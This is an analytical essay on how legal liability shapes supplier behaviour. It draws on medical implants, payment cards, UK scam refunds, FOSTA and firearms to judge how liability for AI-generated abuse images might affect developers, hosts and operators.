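A company that becomes liable for harm done through its products can take more care, raise its prices, or stop serving the customers who create the risk. Economic theory can't settle which an AI company would choose. Medical suppliers, shops, banks and websites have faced the same choice, and researchers have measured some of the results.

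### Medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints, which contained a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

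DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants even though the usual American rule on component suppliers favored it. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar litigation over silicone breast implants, withdrew in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

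Galasso and Luo measured how this affected innovation by comparing patenting in medical device categories that consisted mostly of implants with patenting in other device categories, before and after 1990. They excluded jaw and breast implants, since the failures of those implants might themselves have discouraged inventors. Patenting of other implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of faith in implants is an unlikely explanation. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly, and the published version of the study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022), reports the same result.

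A simple model explains why the suppliers left instead of charging more. Suppose a unit of material costs nothing to produce, and the amounts buyers would pay for it are spread evenly between $0 and $1. The most profitable price is 50 cents, and half the buyers pay it. If each sale adds an expected liability of 40 cents, the most profitable price rises to 70 cents and only 30 percent buy. Once the expected liability exceeds $1, no buyer will pay enough to cover it.

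In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not a measured effect of the exemption. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out any injuries patients avoided because there were fewer new implants, so it doesn't prove the exemption was worthwhile.

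Other evidence suggests that liability often encourages innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which large firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research, and their own earlier finding that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examined lawsuits against leading device makers. It found that both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the categories under litigation, but it found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. The damage in the DuPont case therefore seems to come from suing a distant supplier for whom the market hardly mattered, and not from product liability in general.

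DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safe beyond warning the manufacturer, and it could not monitor how surgeons used one. An open-weight developer is in a similar position once strangers have its model, and many of the businesses that build on the model are also small enough to go bankrupt. But the developer has more control over the danger because it chooses the training data. DuPont could also stop selling to implant makers and still sell to carmakers, while a developer can keep its weights from abusers only by withholding them from everyone.

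### Payment cards

On 1 October 2015 the main card networks changed who pays for fraud with counterfeit cards in American shops. Until then, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss. Under the new rule, the shop bears it if the bank had issued a card with a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. Chips are very hard to copy. If both the bank and the shop have adopted them, the bank still pays.

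Visa reported that counterfeit losses at shops with chip terminals fell by 76 percent between September 2015 and December 2018. That figure measures how well the chip worked, not how much the new liability rule contributed, because some shops would have installed terminals without the rule and there was no group of American shops outside it for comparison. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud with cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, but fraud with cards used remotely rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total fraud increased. Criminals who gave up on shops probably account for only part of the rise in remote fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway.

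A shop could prevent most counterfeit card fraud by buying one certified chip reader, and the payment record proved whether it had done so. It could recover the cost through its general prices, and few shops could afford to stop taking cards. AI developers have one precaution that is nearly as easy to specify, a hash check on training images, but they have no equivalent of the chip reader for a model's outputs. An operator's filters come closer, but nobody can certify that a filter will stop a new kind of prompt.

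### Bank transfers in Britain

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The sending firm and the receiving firm each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. A firm can refuse a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. Under the earlier voluntary code, many sending firms gave refunds, but receiving firms generally paid nothing, even though they had opened the fraudster's account.

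Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compares the rule's first year with April to December 2023. It counts only scams reported within six months, because victims of the earlier scams had had more time to report them. Adjusted for the usual summer peak, losses were about 21 percent lower, or £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65 percent of losses, up from 54 percent.

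The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group and could not determine how much of the fall the rule caused. It relied partly on comparing firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 percent. This difference could reflect the rule, since the worst firms had the most to lose under it, but firms with exceptionally bad figures in one period often improve in the next whatever the rules are.

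The interviews strengthen the case that liability caused the improvement. One firm outside the voluntary code said its new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in fraud controls. Firms that already refunded their customers described smaller changes, mostly to their checks on incoming money, where their liability was new. One would expect this pattern if liability were the cause, and the firms had little reason to overstate the effect of a rule that cost them money.

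The net benefit is small and uncertain. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. However, losses to scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and reduced scams that take longer to come to light, such as fake investments, as much as it reduced the others, Frontier estimates that the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, but it could not measure that growth.

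Firms rejected only about 3 percent of claims for customer carelessness. This is weak evidence that refunds did not make customers careless, since only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew of the policy. PSR (2026) also saw no sign in its figures for the first 18 months that people had become significantly less cautious, and reported that firms had refunded 88 percent of the money lost in eligible cases, or £316 million. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) adds that the regulator saw no evidence of firms leaving the market. The policy may still change, because PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

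Payment firms can monitor transactions, delay suspicious ones and close accounts. Most could absorb the cost of refunds, although for one firm the increase came to 2.6 percent of revenue. Operators of AI models have similar powers over their users, but the harm is harder to trace to them. A transfer identifies both payment firms and the exact loss, while a girl who finds a fake image of herself may not know which service made it, and a refund cannot undo the injury.

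The evaluation also doesn't show that equal shares are best, since Frontier had no other split to compare. A sending firm that used to refund its customers in full can now recover half from the receiving firm, which in theory weakens its incentive to stop the payment. Some of Frontier's interviewees objected that the rule leaves out social media and telephone companies, on whose services many scams begin. The PSR itself says these companies must do their part. A rule that made only operators liable for AI images would face the same objection, because it would leave out the developers whose models the operators run.

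### Online sex advertising

The US law FOSTA, which took effect in April 2018, removed Section 230's protection from websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. It also created a federal offence of running a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after Congress passed the bill. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law, so they did not need the new offence.

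*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), acknowledges that the two events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on the market. GAO found that many sites had moved overseas and that buyers and sellers had scattered across the remaining sites. This made investigations harder, since police had known Backpage well and the company had generally answered legal requests for information.

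Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied 153 US cities, expecting the loss of Backpage and Craigslist to have a larger effect where the two sites had carried more sex advertisements per resident. By the seventh month, every 100 advertisements lost had led to about 73 new ones on other sites, and more than three-quarters of the overall increase went to sites outside the United States. Visitors returned more slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, traffic to the ten leading sites was at 64 percent of its previous level after six months.

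Zeng and colleagues studied the closure of two sites and found no detectable effect on reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, killings of women or rapes. They estimate that trafficking fell by 2.5 percent, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise or a fall of about a quarter. They also warn that reported cases are a poor measure of actual trafficking. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, treats the findings as further proof that the law failed, but they are too uncertain to show that, and the study didn't cover everything the law might do.

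A later draft, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, points the other way. The researchers examined prices on sites where customers review escorts. After FOSTA, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to older groups, which they interpret as a sign that fewer minors were for sale. The evidence is indirect, because the sites don't let reviewers list anyone as under 18, and the ages are customers' guesses. Prices could also have risen because sellers wanted more money for a greater risk of arrest.

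Blunt and Wolf's *Erased*, a study led by sex workers, reports that people in the trade believe the law exposed them to more violence and took away tools they had used to stay safe. This is compatible with the finding on killings and rapes, because those crime figures cover all victims and can't isolate sex workers, who may also be reluctant to go to the police.

Prosecutors hardly used FOSTA's new offence. By March 2021 they had brought one case for its aggravated form, and no victim had won damages under it. They already had racketeering and money laundering laws that worked. A GAO official told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to judge the law a failure after three years. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* calls FOSTA a "cautionary tale", and the law's effect on Craigslist supports that description. Even a law that punishes only knowing help can lead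 an innocent company to decide that a section isn't worth the legal risk.

Advertising sites could read each advertisement, but according to Justice Department officials, the ads rarely showed any sign that someone was being forced. The sites could charge more for the risk. They could also close a section or move abroad, and many did. A company that hosts AI models has similarly limited information. Its easiest response to liability may be to delete a whole category, as CivitAI did with models of real people when payment companies put pressure on it.

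### Firearms

Gunmakers' liability moved in the opposite direction. The federal shield against lawsuits that Mexico tried to get around in *Smith & Wesson* dates from 2005. Comparing gun violence before and after that year gives very weak evidence of what happens when suppliers stop fearing lawsuits, because the shield covered the whole country at once, more than 30 states had already passed protections of their own, and many other things affect gun violence.

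There is better evidence about gun dealers, who sell directly to the buyer. In the late 1990s Chicago sent undercover police into gun shops, posing as people who could not lawfully buy, and sued the shops that sold to them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the supply of new guns to the city's criminals then fell sharply, but they found no such fall in Gary, Indiana, which had tried something similar. Because Chicago used stings and lawsuits at the same time, the study can't isolate the effect of liability.

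A gunmaker can change its designs and choose its dealers, but it doesn't see the final sale. It can raise prices or leave the civilian market, although a maker that acts alone may suffer for it. In 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed to safer designs and stricter rules for its dealers to end some of the lawsuits against it, and gun owners boycotted the company. The reception of Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that an AI developer can face a similar backlash when it adds a safeguard that its competitors lack.

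### How the conditions compare with AI

| Party | Can it prevent the harm? | Can it monitor use? | Can it charge for the risk? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of implant materials | Hardly, beyond warnings | No | Only if the risk is small | Easily |
| Shop that takes cards | Yes, with a chip terminal | Yes | Through its general prices | Only by refusing cards |
| Payment firm | Often, by delaying payments | Yes | Partly | With difficulty |
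| Sex advertising site | Partly, by screening | Advertisements only | Yes | Yes, or it can move abroad |
| Gunmaker | Partly, through design and choice of dealers | Hardly | Yes | Yes, at great cost |
| Open-weight developer | Partly, before release | No | Not if the model is free | Yes, but old copies remain |
| Host | Partly, by checking files | Pages and files only | Hardly, if downloads are free | Yes, by deleting a category |
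| Operator | Often, with filters | Yes, if it keeps and reads logs | Yes | Yes, or it can move abroad |

Liability worked best when applied to shops and payment firms, which could take precautions and could not easily leave. A large AI operator with a known brand, many lawful customers and offices in the victim's country is in roughly the same position. A small undressing website is not, because it can run an open-weight model on a foreign server under a new name, much as the advertising sites moved abroad after 2018.

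The open-weight developer's ability to leave is harder to judge. The implant market was a negligible part of DuPont's business, so DuPont had almost nothing to lose by withdrawing. A company whose main product is an image model has much more to lose and may prefer to pay for safeguards. A large technology company that publishes an image model as a sideline is closer to DuPont's position, and might stop publishing the model or sell access through its own servers instead.

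DuPont's experience is also a warning about vague standards. It withdrew despite a strong legal defence because proving it in court took a decade. By contrast, a shop in 2015 knew exactly which machine would protect it from liability. Developers that must wait for a jury to decide whether their filtering was reasonable have a similar reason to withdraw, even if most of them would win.

Whether liability stops an activity or moves it elsewhere depends partly on what the people involved want. The victim of a bank scam doesn't want to lose the money, so a warning or a delay can stop the crime. Buyers and sellers of sex both wanted to continue, and they soon found other sites. A user who wants an abuse image is more like those buyers, and with open weights he doesn't need a seller. Teenagers who act on impulse may be easier to stop, but evidence from these industries can't show how many users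 are like them.
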